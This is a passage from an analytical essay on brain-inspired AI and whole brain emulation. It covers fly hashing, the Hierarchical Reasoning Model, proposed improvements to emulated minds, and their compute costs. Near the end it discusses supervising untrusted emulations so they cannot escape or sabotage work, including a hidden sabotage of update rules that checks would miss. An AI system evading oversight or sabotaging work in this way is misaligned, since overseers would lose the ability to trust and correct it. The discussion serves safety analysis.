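The team measured how well each method found the 200 nearest neighbours of an item among 10,000. On a set of image descriptions, keeping 4 cells chosen at random scored 17.7%, about what the standard method would get. Keeping the 4 most active scored 32.4%. The team then increased the number of cells to ten times the number of inputs, closer to the proportions in a fly. On the digits, this version scored 44.8%, compared with 16.0% for the standard method. The advantage was largest for very short codes.

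In their supplementary materials, Dasgupta and colleagues also varied the share of inputs that each cell adds. The fly's share, about 10%, gave the most consistent results, though 1% was enough for some of the data and 50% was no better than 10%. The method works best when a few of an item's numbers are much larger than the rest, as they are for smells. The cells that happen to add those large numbers win, and a different item is unlikely to make the same cells win.

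The threefold gain on the digits is less impressive given that the larger version, with 7,840 cells, does about 98 times as much arithmetic as the standard method it was compared with. In *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*, Senge (2026) gave the standard method the same amount of arithmetic as the larger fly version, which for the digits allows 392 rounds instead of 4. The standard method then did better on every dataset. The smaller fly version, which does as much arithmetic as the original standard method, still beat it at short code lengths when Senge repeated the 2017 tests. So the fly's method performs better per active cell, but not necessarily per calculation. That could be valuable on hardware where active units use the most resources, though Senge did not test this.

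The fly's codes are also too varied for a program to save time by putting items with the same code in one bin and searching only that bin. The fly's method produced about 860,000 different codes for a million image descriptions. Sharma and Navlakha (2018), in *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, called the original method unusable in practice for this reason. They gave each item a second, much shorter code for choosing a bin, and used the long code only to rank the items in that bin.

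Sharma and Navlakha also stopped keeping a fixed number of winners. In their version, DenseFly, every cell whose sum is above zero counts as active (the inputs average zero, so many sums are negative). On one set of word data, with all methods at the same nominal code length, DenseFly scored 0.395 on a measure of search accuracy, the fly's method 0.212, and the standard method 0.106. In another comparison on word data, DenseFly was almost as accurate as a stronger version of the standard method and took about 40% of the time and memory. They proved that DenseFly is approximately the standard method with many more rounds, but with less computation. The fly thus contributed a more efficient way of doing something computer scientists already did, and DenseFly left out the competition between cells that had seemed so important in 2017.

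Others have kept adjusting the method. *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* (Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues, 2020) replaced the random connections with ones that learn from the data by a rule modelled on synapses. *On Design Choices in Similarity-Preserving Sparse Randomized Embeddings* (Kleyko and Rachkovskij, 2025) found that the results depend drastically on choices such as how to prepare the data and how to pick the active cells. *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* applies the method to a gas sensor that follows the fly closely, spreading 16 inputs over 640 cells and keeping the top 32.

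### Does the fly's actual wiring help?

Dasgupta and colleagues connected their artificial cells at random because nobody had yet mapped the real connections. Several fly connectomes now include them, so Senge put the wiring of four flies into the algorithm. For comparison, Senge shuffled which signals go to the same Kenyon cell. The shuffle preserved how many cells each signal reached and how many signals each cell received, so any difference in the results had to come from the fly's particular combinations of signals.

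The real wiring usually did slightly worse than the shuffled wiring. Senge compared them across 168 combinations of brain hemisphere, type of data and code length. The real wiring did worse in 134 of these, and the median difference was 1.6%. In tests with measured responses to odours, the disadvantage depended on how Senge filled gaps in the measurements.

Some signals reach far more Kenyon cells than others. In one fly, the best-connected signal reached 473 cells, compared with an average of about 195. Making these numbers equal improved the search by 4 to 6% on average. But much the same signals were best connected in all four flies, and some of them respond to food, so the unevenness may well be useful to an animal that lives on rotting fruit. If so, an engineer who copied the real wiring would also copy a bias suited to the fly's diet.

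Shuffling did far more damage in Shiu and colleagues' model of feeding, because that reflex needs particular sensory neurons to reach a particular motor neuron. The smell code apparently needs only enough variety among its cells. Evidence from locusts supports this interpretation. *Effect of Circuit Structure on Odor Representation in the Insect Olfactory System* (Rajagopalan and Assisi, 2020) reports that each of a locust's Kenyon cells receives input from about half of the neurons that could supply it, a far larger share than in flies, yet the circuit does the same job.

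A principle that still works after the wiring is shuffled is easy to move to a machine, because an engineer can write it in a few lines without the connectome. For this algorithm, complete connectomes added nothing useful to what neuroscientists knew in 2017. Senge's paper is a single-author preprint about one circuit, and its model treats each connection as either present or absent, so it is too little evidence to conclude that wiring never matters to AI. Still, anyone who builds a network from a connectome should make the same comparison with shuffled wiring.

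### Borrowing in both directions

The best-known AI design based on neuroscience is the convolutional network, which dominated computer vision for most of the 2010s. In a survey of brain-inspired AI, Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) trace it to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded from the visual cortex of cats around 1960. Some of the cells they found respond to an edge in one place, and others to the same edge anywhere nearby. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network with alternating layers of units modeled on these two kinds of cell.

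The idea for convolutional networks came from the brain, but engineers soon stopped following the biology. A convolutional network looks for the same small pattern everywhere in a picture, so what it learns about one corner applies to all the others. Brains have no known way to copy synapses from place to place like this. From the late 1980s engineers trained these networks by backpropagation, a method that did not come from the brain, and later gains came largely from bigger networks and more training pictures. Neuroscientists have since found that networks trained to recognise objects predict activity in monkeys' visual cortex fairly well.

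Learning from errors in predicted reward has a different history. A program estimates how much reward V(s) it can expect from its present situation s. It acts, receives a reward r, finds itself in situation s′, and computes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If δ is positive, things went better than expected and the program raises its estimate. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed this method in the 1980s from psychologists' theories of how animals learn. By the early 1990s it had produced a backgammon program that played at nearly the level of the best people. Only in 1997 did Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague show that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much as if they were signalling δ. The idea came from animal behaviour, and neuroscientists confirmed it in the brain after it was already working in machines.

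Sometimes a finding about the brain is interesting neuroscience but only confirms a method that computer scientists already had. *A neural theory for counting memories* takes a method they use to count how often items turn up in a stream of data, and finds evidence of something similar in the same part of the insect brain that makes smell tags.

### A reasoning model inspired by the cortex

It can be hard to tell how much a biological idea contributed to a machine's success. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), from the company Sapient Intelligence, presented a network inspired by how brain regions work together at different speeds. As *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it, the model has 27 million parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models, and consists of two modules. The low-level module updates itself several times for each update of the high-level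 module.

The model attracted attention for scoring about 40% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles with coloured grids, when several much larger language models were scoring lower. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to the company's paper, replacing an ordinary transformer (the standard design for language models) with the hierarchical one, and letting the model decide when to stop, more than doubled performance. But the comparison changed two things at once, so it doesn't show how much the hierarchy contributed.

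In August 2025 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, ran ablations on the model. When it replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size, the model did almost as well. An outer loop, in which the model repeatedly feeds its answer back in and refines it, mattered much more, though the paper had said little about it. The training data mattered too. The company had multiplied the puzzles by rotating the grids and swapping the colours, and had trained the model on the examples from the puzzles it would later be tested on. According to *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026), models of this family do not see a puzzle's examples when they solve it, but rely on a code for that puzzle learned in training. This falls short of a person's ability to look at an unfamiliar puzzle and work out the rule.

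A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, published the Tiny Recursive Model, which dropped the hierarchy. It repeatedly applies a single network of about 7 million parameters to its own output. According to *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025), it can match or exceed the more complicated designs, and later analyses suggest that the original model's gains came largely from repetition rather than hierarchy.

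Repetition is itself a principle of the brain, since the cortex is full of loops that send signals back to where they came from, but engineers had been using networks with loops for decades. The company's paper added the pair of modules running at different speeds from neuroscience, and this turned out to be the part the model needed least.

Other systems have since overtaken both models' scores. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey from March 2026, reports that a system combining several models had reached 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on its harder successor. The survey found that the leading entries in ARC Prize's 2025 competition all used some cycle of proposing an answer, checking it and correcting it. The winner used the Tiny Recursive Model as one of its components. Later systems therefore kept the useful part of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which had not come from the brain.

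### Copying a brain or learning from it

These cases bear on an objection to brain emulation as a whole. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) distinguishes three paths to general AI. On the manual path, researchers invent the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and then combine them. On the second path, which Clune favours, an algorithm discovers the building blocks, as evolution did. The third is the "mimic path", which copies animal brains faithfully. Clune thinks it is unlikely to be the fastest because it gives up the efficiencies of abstraction. Even if an ordinary artificial network could do everything that a column of cortex does, someone committed to copying would still simulate the real column in full detail, which takes far more computation. The instruments needed to find out what is happening inside a working brain are also hard to build.

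This is a strong argument against emulation as a way to get AI with little effort. It is weaker against the laboratory proposal, whose supporters want to copy the column to find out which simpler network could replace it. Clune counts using general principles from neuroscience as part of the manual path, so the laboratory proposal starts on another of his paths and ends on the manual one. His objection is then about whether copying first is worth the effort. It would not have been for the fly's smell circuit, where a few facts about anatomy and firing rates were enough.

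Another of Clune's arguments bears more directly on premise 3. He points out that in machine learning, solutions designed by people tend to be replaced by solutions that machines learn. Until about 2012, programs for recognising objects relied on expert-designed features, such as detectors for edges and textures. Networks that learned their own features then did better. Clune expects the same to happen to architectures and learning rules. If he is right, a principle that researchers extracted from a brain might help for a few years, until a search found something better.

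Clune's own research suggests a compromise, which is to borrow a mechanism from the brain and use training to work out the details. In brains, some neurons release chemicals that affect how readily other connections change, which is called neuromodulation. Clune and his colleagues gave artificial networks a similar ability, and the networks learned how to use it through training. Networks tend to forget old tasks as they learn new ones, but one of these could learn a sequence of 600 tasks while largely avoiding the problem.

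Someone who expects more from the brain can plausibly reply that engineers have borrowed so little from it because neuroscientists understand so little of it. Engineers have borrowed mainly from the parts that neuroscientists understand best, such as early vision and the response to reward. They could hardly have borrowed the brain's way of learning over days and weeks, since nobody knows how that works. But the record would also fit if most of what remains to be learned about the brain were useless to engineers, or if they were going to discover it anyway. The reply would be more convincing if the number of useful borrowed ideas had grown along with knowledge of the brain.

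Mineault and colleagues, who are interested in which features of the brain could make AI safer, take a position between these two. They think it would be easiest to copy selected features at the level of the task or the algorithm, and they expect detailed simulation of whole brains to be many years off and very inefficient. But they warn that it is hard to predict which properties of the brain are critical, and that researchers looking only at the higher levels may miss details that matter. Probably the best reason to want an emulation for this purpose is that researchers could use it to test which details matter.

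### Principles found without an emulation

None of the principles in this history came from a whole emulation. Neuroscientists found them with electrodes and microscopes, psychologists by watching animals learn, and computer scientists by thinking about computers. The history therefore supports only part of premise 3. Engineers can improve on a principle from a brain once they have it, as Sharma and Navlakha did with the fly's, but the history doesn't show that such improvements add up to greater intelligence. DenseFly can search a million pictures better than a fly could, but it can't do the other things a fly does.

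The record is probably also biased towards success. Researchers publish the borrowings that work and tend to forget the rest, so nobody knows what share of attempts fail. Even an apparent success can owe little to the brain, as with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model. An outside group discovered this by removing the borrowed principle and checking whether the machine got worse. Few older claims of brain inspiration have been tested this way.

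The larger difficulty for the laboratory proposal is that researchers have so far found useful principles without an emulation. Principles that only an emulation could reveal would most likely concern things that are hard to study in one small circuit, such as how brain regions coordinate, or how a person learns for decades without forgetting much of what they learned earlier. Engineers have borrowed very little from the brain on either subject, so their past successes and failures are a poor guide to how much they would gain from such principles.

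## What in an emulated brain could be improved, and what might the changes damage?

Researchers with a working emulation of a person, one that learns, could alter any number in it, but they would still have to decide which numbers to alter. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, points out that a mind must understand its own architecture well enough to know which modifications are sensible. Engineers can design an AI to be easy to modify and let it read its own design documents, but the brain has no such documents.

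### More neurons

The simplest change is to add neurons to a region. People with bigger brains score slightly better on intelligence tests. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) puts the correlation at about 0.33, and an updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), puts it at about 0.4. *Meta-Analysis of Associations between Human Brain Volume and Intelligence Differences* (Pietschnig and colleagues, 2015) reports only 0.24. On these figures, people whose brains are one standard deviation larger than average score about 4 to 6 IQ points higher. Some of this difference may come from factors that affect both brain size and intelligence, such as childhood nutrition, so adding neurons might raise scores by less.

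Where the neurons go also matters. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. But Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found in *The Elephant Brain in Numbers* (2014) that about 98% of them are in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. The elephant's cortex has about a third as many neurons as a human's.

Suppose an engineer duplicates every neuron in a region of cortex and gives each duplicate the same connections as its original. Every neuron that receives input from the region now gets twice as much, so she halves the strength of those synapses. The region then does what it did before, but slightly more reliably. If the random errors in the originals and duplicates are independent, they partly cancel, which reduces the noise by about 30%.

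For the region to do anything new, the duplicates have to learn something different from the originals. She therefore needs an abstraction that describes how a region divides work among its neurons as it learns. She might not need one if the emulation's own update rules led the duplicates to take on new functions. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues reported in *Activation of the Primary Visual Cortex by Braille Reading in Blind Subjects* (1996) that part of the visual cortex becomes active when people who lost their sight early in life read Braille. So cortex can take on unfamiliar work, but it is probably much less flexible in an adult, and the first emulations would most likely be copies of adults.

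### Keeping more in mind

Most people can keep only about four unrelated things in mind at once. Sotala suggests that extra parallel computing power could act like a larger working memory, letting a mind follow more trains of thought and consider more in a decision. This is one of the more promising changes because people who do well on tests of working memory also tend to reason well.

Attempts to get the same benefit by training have been disappointing. *Working Memory Training Does Not Improve Performance on Measures of Intelligence* (Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme, 2016) reviewed these attempts and found that practice made people better at the memory tasks and similar ones, but not at reasoning. The training may have taught them tricks for the tasks without enlarging working memory itself, so this is only weak evidence against enlarging it directly.

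To extend working memory, an engineer would first have to know what limits it. Some psychologists think it has a fixed number of slots, in which case an extra slot would be useless until the rest of the brain learned to store and retrieve items there. Others think the items share a limited resource, so that each extra item makes the rest less precise. In that case, less noise or more neurons might be enough. An emulation would be an excellent way to find out which is right, because researchers could watch every neuron while the emulated person tried to remember one more thing.

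A small memory might also be useful. Jeffrey Elman argued in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks* (1993) that a limited memory helps children learn language. His artificial network learned a complicated grammar only when he restricted its memory at first and then gradually extended it. But Douglas Rohde and David Plaut found in 1999 that starting small gave similar networks no advantage, and it is still unclear whether the human limit does any good.

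### Learning by a different rule

The best direct evidence that changing a brain can improve its learning comes from mice. Synapses in the forebrain contain a receptor that opens when a signal arrives while the receiving neuron is already active, and this starts the process that strengthens the synapse. Young animals have more of a version of this receptor that stays open longer. In *Genetic Enhancement of Learning and Memory in Mice* (1999), Ya-Ping Tang, Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of the gene for NR2B, which forms part of that version. As adults, the mice did better on several tests of learning and memory, including recognising objects and finding a hidden platform in a pool.

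Tsien's team chose this gene because they had a theory about what the receptor was for. They understood one abstraction, coincidence detection, and changed it without understanding the rest of the mouse. This is a small example of what premise 3 requires. But two years later, Feng Wei and colleagues found in *Genetic Enhancement of Inflammatory Pain by Forebrain NR2B Overexpression* that mice with the change also reacted more strongly to lasting pain.

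Faster learning has costs even in a very simple system. Suppose a commuter keeps an estimate x of how long she'll wait for her bus. After each wait y, she updates it by the rule

x ← x + α(y − x)

where α is her learning rate. Suppose the waits vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. In the long run, her estimate's typical error is 5 × √(α/(2 − α)) minutes, or about 1.1 minutes if α is 0.1 and 2.9 minutes if α is 0.5. If the timetable changes, though, the faster rule closes half the gap after one wait, while the slower one takes seven. The better rate depends on how often timetables change.

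In *Learning the Value of Information in an Uncertain World*, Timothy Behrens and colleagues (2007) found that people learned faster when the odds in a game were changing often. An engineer who turned up the learning rate everywhere would interfere with that adjustment. To do better, she would need to know both the brain's learning rule and how the brain sets its learning rate in each situation.

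### Without a skull or a stomach

The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy, according to Bostrom and Sandberg. In newborns it uses about 60%. The birth canal also limits the size of a baby's head. An emulation doesn't have these limits, although its computers cost money. An engineer could therefore look for features of the brain that exist only to save energy or space and remove them.

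Features that save energy are hard to remove safely because they may also have another function. In the fly's smell circuit, one neuron silences most of the cells. An engineer might reasonably guess that it exists to save energy and remove it. In the eight-cell version, all eight cells would then fire for all four odours, so every odour would have the same tag.

Sharma and Navlakha improved on the fly's design by letting more cells stay active, but they knew what the tag was for, and their version kept many cells silent in another way.

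Signals in an emulation could also be made to travel faster than in a brain. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, and many in the cortex are far slower. Speeding up every process in an emulation by the same factor would produce the same thoughts sooner. Shortening only the delays between neurons could change what the emulation learns, because learning at many synapses depends on timing. A synapse tends to strengthen if its signal arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and to weaken if it arrives just after.

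Suppose neuron A's signal takes 10 milliseconds to reach neuron B, and B fires 6 milliseconds after A. The signal arrives 4 milliseconds after B fires, and the synapse weakens. If an engineer cuts the delay to 2 milliseconds, the signal arrives 4 milliseconds before B fires, and the same synapse strengthens. Over months, the emulation would learn different things from the same experiences. Some animals also use delays to compute. Barn owls, for example, use them to compare when a sound reaches each ear and work out where it came from. An engineer would have to know which delays the brain relies on before removing any.

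### Connecting a mind to software

An emulated person could also have a direct connection to a calculator or database, or gain a new kind of mental ability. Sotala describes Yudkowsky's idea of a "codic cortex", which would perceive computer code the way the visual cortex perceives objects. Just as a person can see that a ball is blue in yellow or red light, a programmer with a codic cortex might easily see that two very different-looking programs compute the same thing.

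To link an emulated brain to a device such as a calculator, an engineer needs to know, though perhaps not exactly, how the brain represents what it sends and what form of reply it can use. In a cochlear implant, about 20 electrodes stand in for several thousand sensory cells in the ear, yet many people who lost their hearing as adults learn to understand speech with the implant. An emulated brain might similarly learn to use a calculator's signals. It would be slower to learn a sense it had never had, just as adults who were born deaf usually benefit much less from an implant.

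A built-in calculator would add only a little, because people can already read answers off a screen. Replacing a slow mental process with a better algorithm might achieve more. Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for about 43,000. But the programmers had an exact statement of that problem. A researcher would need something close to that before she could write a replacement for a mental process such as noticing which idea is worth pursuing, and nobody has an exact statement of what that process does.

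The advantage of a link over the other changes is that the engineer can disconnect it. The person may miss it or have forgotten how to work without it, but most of the original brain is still there.

### Why people haven't evolved to be cleverer

These examples suggest a general reason to doubt that brains are easy to improve. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, describes intelligence as many specialised parts that depend on one another, much as a person dies without a heart because every other organ needs it. He expects designers to want to simplify the brain's design, and warns that they may leave out something important. For example, the brain's machinery for recognising faces looks like a specialised social tool, but some evidence from brain damage suggests that it also helps people acquire other fine visual skills. An engineer who reused that cortex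 for algebra might therefore damage a radiologist's ability to read X-rays as well as her ability to recognise faces.

Bostrom and Sandberg ask why, if a change would be such an improvement, people haven't already evolved that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Natural selection has had a very long time to produce any simple change that would make a brain much better at everything. But they also describe three kinds of answer to the challenge that would make a proposed change more plausible.

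Some changes to the brain might be improvements now because the trade-offs have changed since it evolved. Concentrating on one thing for hours may have been dangerous for a hunter-gatherer, who had to watch for predators, but it is valuable now. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a greater capacity for abstract thought might be worth having even if it left less cortex for smell, movement planning or navigation. An emulation that runs on a computer and does mathematics might lose very little by giving up some of those abilities.

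Another answer is that evolution could not make the change. It can't make silicon chips, for instance. It also has difficulty making several changes that are useful only together. Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five independent genes, each present in 20% of a population. One individual in 3,125 would have all five, so selection could hardly favour the combination, whereas a designer could make all five changes at once.

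Evolution is also slow. Bostrom and Sandberg calculate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it. Writing is only about 220 generations old, so brains are probably not yet well adapted to it.

The third answer is that people want things that evolution didn't select for. Greater compassion might have harmed an early human who spared an enemy, but helped everyone else. The same could be true of mathematical ability if it took time and attention away from having children.

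If none of these answers fits, Bostrom and Sandberg advise suspecting a hidden drawback. Drugs that keep people awake are an example, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands its other functions. Sotala mentions editing an emulation so that it no longer gets bored or tired. This might help a researcher, but it could also have a hidden drawback, because boredom may be part of what makes people abandon a hopeless line of work.

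This reply convincingly rebuts the claim that evolution has left nothing to improve, and it applies better to emulations than to living patients, whose brains need energy from food and had to fit through the birth canal. But it doesn't identify the improvements. To use it, an engineer has to know why a brain has a certain feature. Experiments on an emulation can help by showing what the feature does now, but they can't show what it did for people 100,000 years ago. Removing the limit on brain size at birth also helps little unless the engineer knows how to grow more cortex and connect it to an adult brain.

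### Trying changes without knowing why they work

Shulman describes a way to avoid most of this work. An emulation's owners could make thousands or millions of copies, alter each one to mimic the effects of a drug, an operation or a genetic change, and test them all. He expects most copies to be cognitively impaired or mentally ill. The owners would keep the few that did better, use them as templates for the next round, and delete the rest.

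Koene (2011) also wants to experiment on emulated minds, but more cautiously. He proposes changing a mind's abilities, and even its reward functions, gradually and tentatively, while preserving behaviour directed at survival.

Blind search works best when a single change helps by itself. Testing 1,000 possible changes one at a time takes 1,000 trials, but testing every combination of three would take about 166 million. A search that keeps only single changes that help will never find an improvement that needs three changes at once, which is also why the eye in Yudkowsky's example couldn't evolve. People who understand the parts could guess which three changes belong together.

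Some kinds of damage also appear slowly, and an emulation that runs five times faster than a person still needs two years to live through ten years of experience. If its owners test each copy for a week, they will select changes that look good after a week, including some that cause depression or delusions later. They will also select for whatever the test measures. A copy chosen for its score on mathematics problems might have become better at mathematics, or it might only have become less willing to stop working on the problems to do anything else.

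Understanding reduces the number of changes to try, but each change still needs testing, since the theory that led Tsien's team to NR2B didn't predict the effect on pain. A sensible project would probably combine understanding with blind search. If blind search found a copy that reasoned better, researchers could compare it with the original, undo parts of the change one at a time, and work out why it helped.

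Blind search raises a serious moral objection. If emulations can suffer, most of the copies in such an experiment would be people deliberately harmed and then deleted. Anyone who agreed to be the original would have to be comfortable with this. A project might therefore begin with unusually reckless or callous people, whose values it would then try to preserve.

### Changes to what a person wants

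People can lose fairly large amounts of brain tissue and still talk and reason, yet small chemical changes can strongly affect learning and behaviour. Ordinary doses of some sedatives make it hard to form new memories. Drugs that act like dopamine, which doctors prescribe for Parkinson's disease, can change what people want. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub et al., 2010) assessed 3,090 patients for compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour, and found at least one of these in 17% of patients taking such a drug and 7% of the others. A survey at one point in time can't prove that the drugs caused the behaviour, but it often stops when doctors reduce the dose.

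Dopamine neurons seem to signal δ, the error in predicted reward that drives learning. An engineer who adjusted that signal to make an emulation learn faster could also make it gamble compulsively, because the brain circuits that learn how to get things overlap with those that learn what is worth getting.

People can differ in thousands of genes and still be healthy and recognisably human. Some early studies linked how well people think to a difference of one amino acid in an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, but when Jennifer Barnett and colleagues combined the evidence in 2008, they found little or no effect. However, evolution has already removed most of the variants that do serious harm, and an engineer's new edits would not have gone through that selection.

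An emulation might be damaged before anyone tries to improve it. If its builders don't know how synapses change over days, they may train an artificial network to predict those changes. The copy might behave like the original for half a minute and then slowly become a different person. If the network strengthened certain synapses by an extra 0.1% each day, and nothing corrected the error, they would be 44% too strong after a year.

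It is much easier to test whether a copy solves problems than whether it would change its mind about a friend as the original would. Training on useful work could therefore make the copy more capable without making it more like the person. Lappalainen and colleagues' models of fly vision show this risk on a small scale, since some did the task almost equally well with a different mechanism from the fly's.

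Shulman expects competition to make these risks worse, because owners who refuse a change that increases productivity but might cause insanity or alter a copy's values may go out of business. He proposes testing copies psychologically and in staged situations, inspecting their software directly, and replacing each copy with a fresh one before its values have time to drift. Replacing copies could work for short tasks but is less useful for research, because a scientist who is reset each week can't build on what she learned. Even if the project kept her notes, it would lose much of the skill she had gained from experience.

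Sotala mentions another safeguard, a formal proof that a change leaves a mind's goals intact. For an emulated person, someone would first have to specify formally what she cares about. An emulation free to edit its own motives could also harm itself in ways it wouldn't want to undo. Sotala's example is an emulation that can't bear the death of its friends and makes itself believe they are still alive.

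### Using flawed copies to make better ones

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, considers what to do if flawed copies come first. The earliest useful emulations might resemble "brain-damaged amnesiacs" whose makers had gradually altered them to work better. A company or country that waited for faithful copies could give an enormous advantage to one that didn't. Shulman proposes having the untrusted emulations work on making trustworthy ones, under close supervision so that they can't escape or sabotage the project. He argues that this could greatly shorten the wait for trustworthy emulations.

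How much it helps depends on how much human supervision it needs. A formula that Sotala quotes for parallel computers, Amdahl's law, gives a rough idea. If emulations do a share f of the work at n times human speed, and people do the rest, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

If emulations work a hundred times faster than people, a project that leaves 10% of the work to humans goes about 9 times faster than one done entirely by humans. If humans do only 1%, it goes about 50 times faster. Supervisors would therefore be under strong pressure to check less.

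The task suits supervision in one way, because a faithful emulation has a clear target, the person whose brain it copies. People can check its memories and habits against that person's records and friends' accounts. But a saboteur could make a small change to an update rule so that the effects appeared only years later, and these checks would not reveal it in time.

### Starting from a person

The main argument for improving an emulation rather than some other system is that an emulated person already has human values, so nobody has to specify them. Even if a few are lost or distorted, the rest may still be much closer to what people want than the goals of a badly designed AI. An emulated person can also notice that something is wrong, report it and refuse the next change. After becoming only slightly cleverer, they might decide it was safest to stop there and work on the problem by other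 means.

An emulation inherits human vices along with human values. People with great power often abuse it, and an emulated person might have more power than anyone in history while living in circumstances that no human has experienced. If a dose of a drug can alter her personality, it is hard to be confident that the far bigger change of making her much more intelligent would leave it intact. Engineers choose the architecture of a designed system, record how they trained it, and can retrain it if they don't like the result, but they can't do that with a person. A language model also learns a good deal about human values from what people have written.

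Neither side's strongest claim holds up very well. People can know a system's architecture without understanding the system, as attempts to trace circuits in language models showed. A model can also describe human values accurately without acting on them. But an emulation has human values by construction only if it is a faithful copy, and only until someone changes it. The argument that emulations would have human values is strongest if nobody edits them, as in Salamon's plan to use emulated people to design safe AI.

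Researchers could measure the damage from small edits by running an edited copy and an unedited one through the same experiences for several years and comparing their choices. The unedited copy serves as a control, because people's values change with age anyway. A designed AI has no original that people have known and trusted for decades to compare it with.

This comparison becomes less informative as the edits accumulate. Suppose the improved copy rejects something the original firmly believes, such as that it is wrong to deceive people for their own good. She may have found a flaw in the original's reasoning, or she may have lost something the original was right to care about. The original could ask her to explain, but a much more intelligent copy may be able to argue persuasively in either case.

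## Would each improvement speed up the next?

Premise 4 is that an improved system will be better at finding and improving abstractions. Premise 5 is that the difficulty of finding more will not grow faster than the ability to find them. An abstraction could speed up the search for more without making anyone cleverer. If a short program can do the job of a million emulated neurons, the emulation needs fewer computers, and its owners can run more copies of the people who study it. This is probably the first benefit of understanding, and it is easier to quantify than a gain in intelligence.

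### What an emulated researcher would cost

Nobody knows how much computing power a human emulation needs, because nobody knows how detailed it must be. Zanichelli and colleagues call the requirements "radically uncertain" and note that Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates ran from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. They describe two scenarios so that they can calculate specific requirements. In the simpler one, a neuron adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, much as in the model of the fly's brain. In the more detailed one, each neuron has five compartments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, and each synapse becomes briefly stronger or weaker after use. Both leave out long-term learning.

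*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* takes the detailed scenario's requirement, about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, from the data behind that report. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) that 10¹⁵ operations a second would more likely than not be enough to do the brain's work. The first figure is 14,000 times the second, but it does not follow that researchers who understood the brain could run 14,000 emulations on the computers that one emulation needs now.

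But no known program performs tasks as well as a brain does with 10¹⁵ operations a second. Carlsmith reasoned largely from how many signals pass through the brain's synapses and how much computation each might involve, and he warned that the right software could be very hard to create. His figure is also for a machine that matches the brain's performance on tasks. Such a machine need not have any particular person's memories, so it might not be an emulation.

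Part of the gap could be closed without understanding the brain any better. The detailed scenario updates every synapse 10,000 times a second, although neurons in the cortex typically fire only one to five times a second. A program could update a synapse only when a signal reaches it. According to the essay on the AI transition, synapses account for 98% of the computation, and this change would reduce their share about 800-fold if neurons fire once a second on average. The neurons themselves would still need constant updating, so the total would fall only about 44-fold. Moving signals between thousands of chips would offset some of that reduction. With long-term learning added and other ordinary savings made, the essay's central estimate is about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. That is 600 times Carlsmith's figure, so if he is right, abstractions could reduce the remaining computation by far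 less than the first comparison suggests.

Memory is a more serious limit than arithmetic. The computers have to store the strength and recent history of each of 170 trillion synapses, whether or not a signal is passing through it. The essay estimates that this takes roughly 3.5 petabytes. An Nvidia H100, the high-end AI chip the essay uses as a unit, has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so storing everything takes about 44,000 chips, even if their processors are idle most of the time. The essay gives a range of 10,000 to 40,000 chips per emulation. The lower figures depend on deleting the weakest synapses, and nobody has shown that this is safe.

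Replacing part of the emulation with a simpler program may save arithmetic without saving much money. The cerebellum has about 80% of the brain's neurons, so a short program that replaced it would remove most of the work of updating neurons. But most of those neurons are tiny cells with only about four inputs each, so replacing them would probably free much less memory, and the emulation would still need nearly as many chips.

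Waiting for better computers is also less helpful than it sounds, because memory has grown much more slowly than processing power. Zanichelli and colleagues compare El Capitan, a leading supercomputer of 2024, with Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004. El Capitan has about 42,400 times the processing power but only about 540 times the memory.

### How many researchers, and how fast?

An emulation has to run in steps, each covering a tenth of a millisecond of the brain's time. All the chips must finish a step and exchange signals before any can start the next. At five times real time, a step can last 20 microseconds. By the essay's calculation, updating the neurons takes about 11 microseconds, which leaves some time for communication. At ten times real time, a step could last only 10 microseconds, which is too short even for updating the neurons. The essay therefore puts the maximum speed at about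 five times that of a living brain. Using more chips would speed up the arithmetic, but at a hundred times real time a step would last only about as long as one message takes to cross the network and return.

Running an emulation at even five times real time would be a big advance. In 2024 Lu and colleagues used 14,000 chips to run a model with as many neurons as a human brain. Although the neurons were simplified, each second of brain activity took about two minutes to compute.

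According to the essay, an AI model, Claude, wrote most of the appendices containing these calculations, so the figures for the cost and number of emulated researchers are best treated as rough. At 2 dollars per chip per hour, an emulation using 20,000 chips costs 40,000 dollars an hour. If it runs five times faster than a person, an hour of its work costs 8,000 dollars, compared with about 200 dollars for a senior professional. The essay relies on a forecast that the world will own the equivalent of 100 million such chips by the end of 2027. One per cent of them could run 50 emulations, which would do the work of about 250 people.

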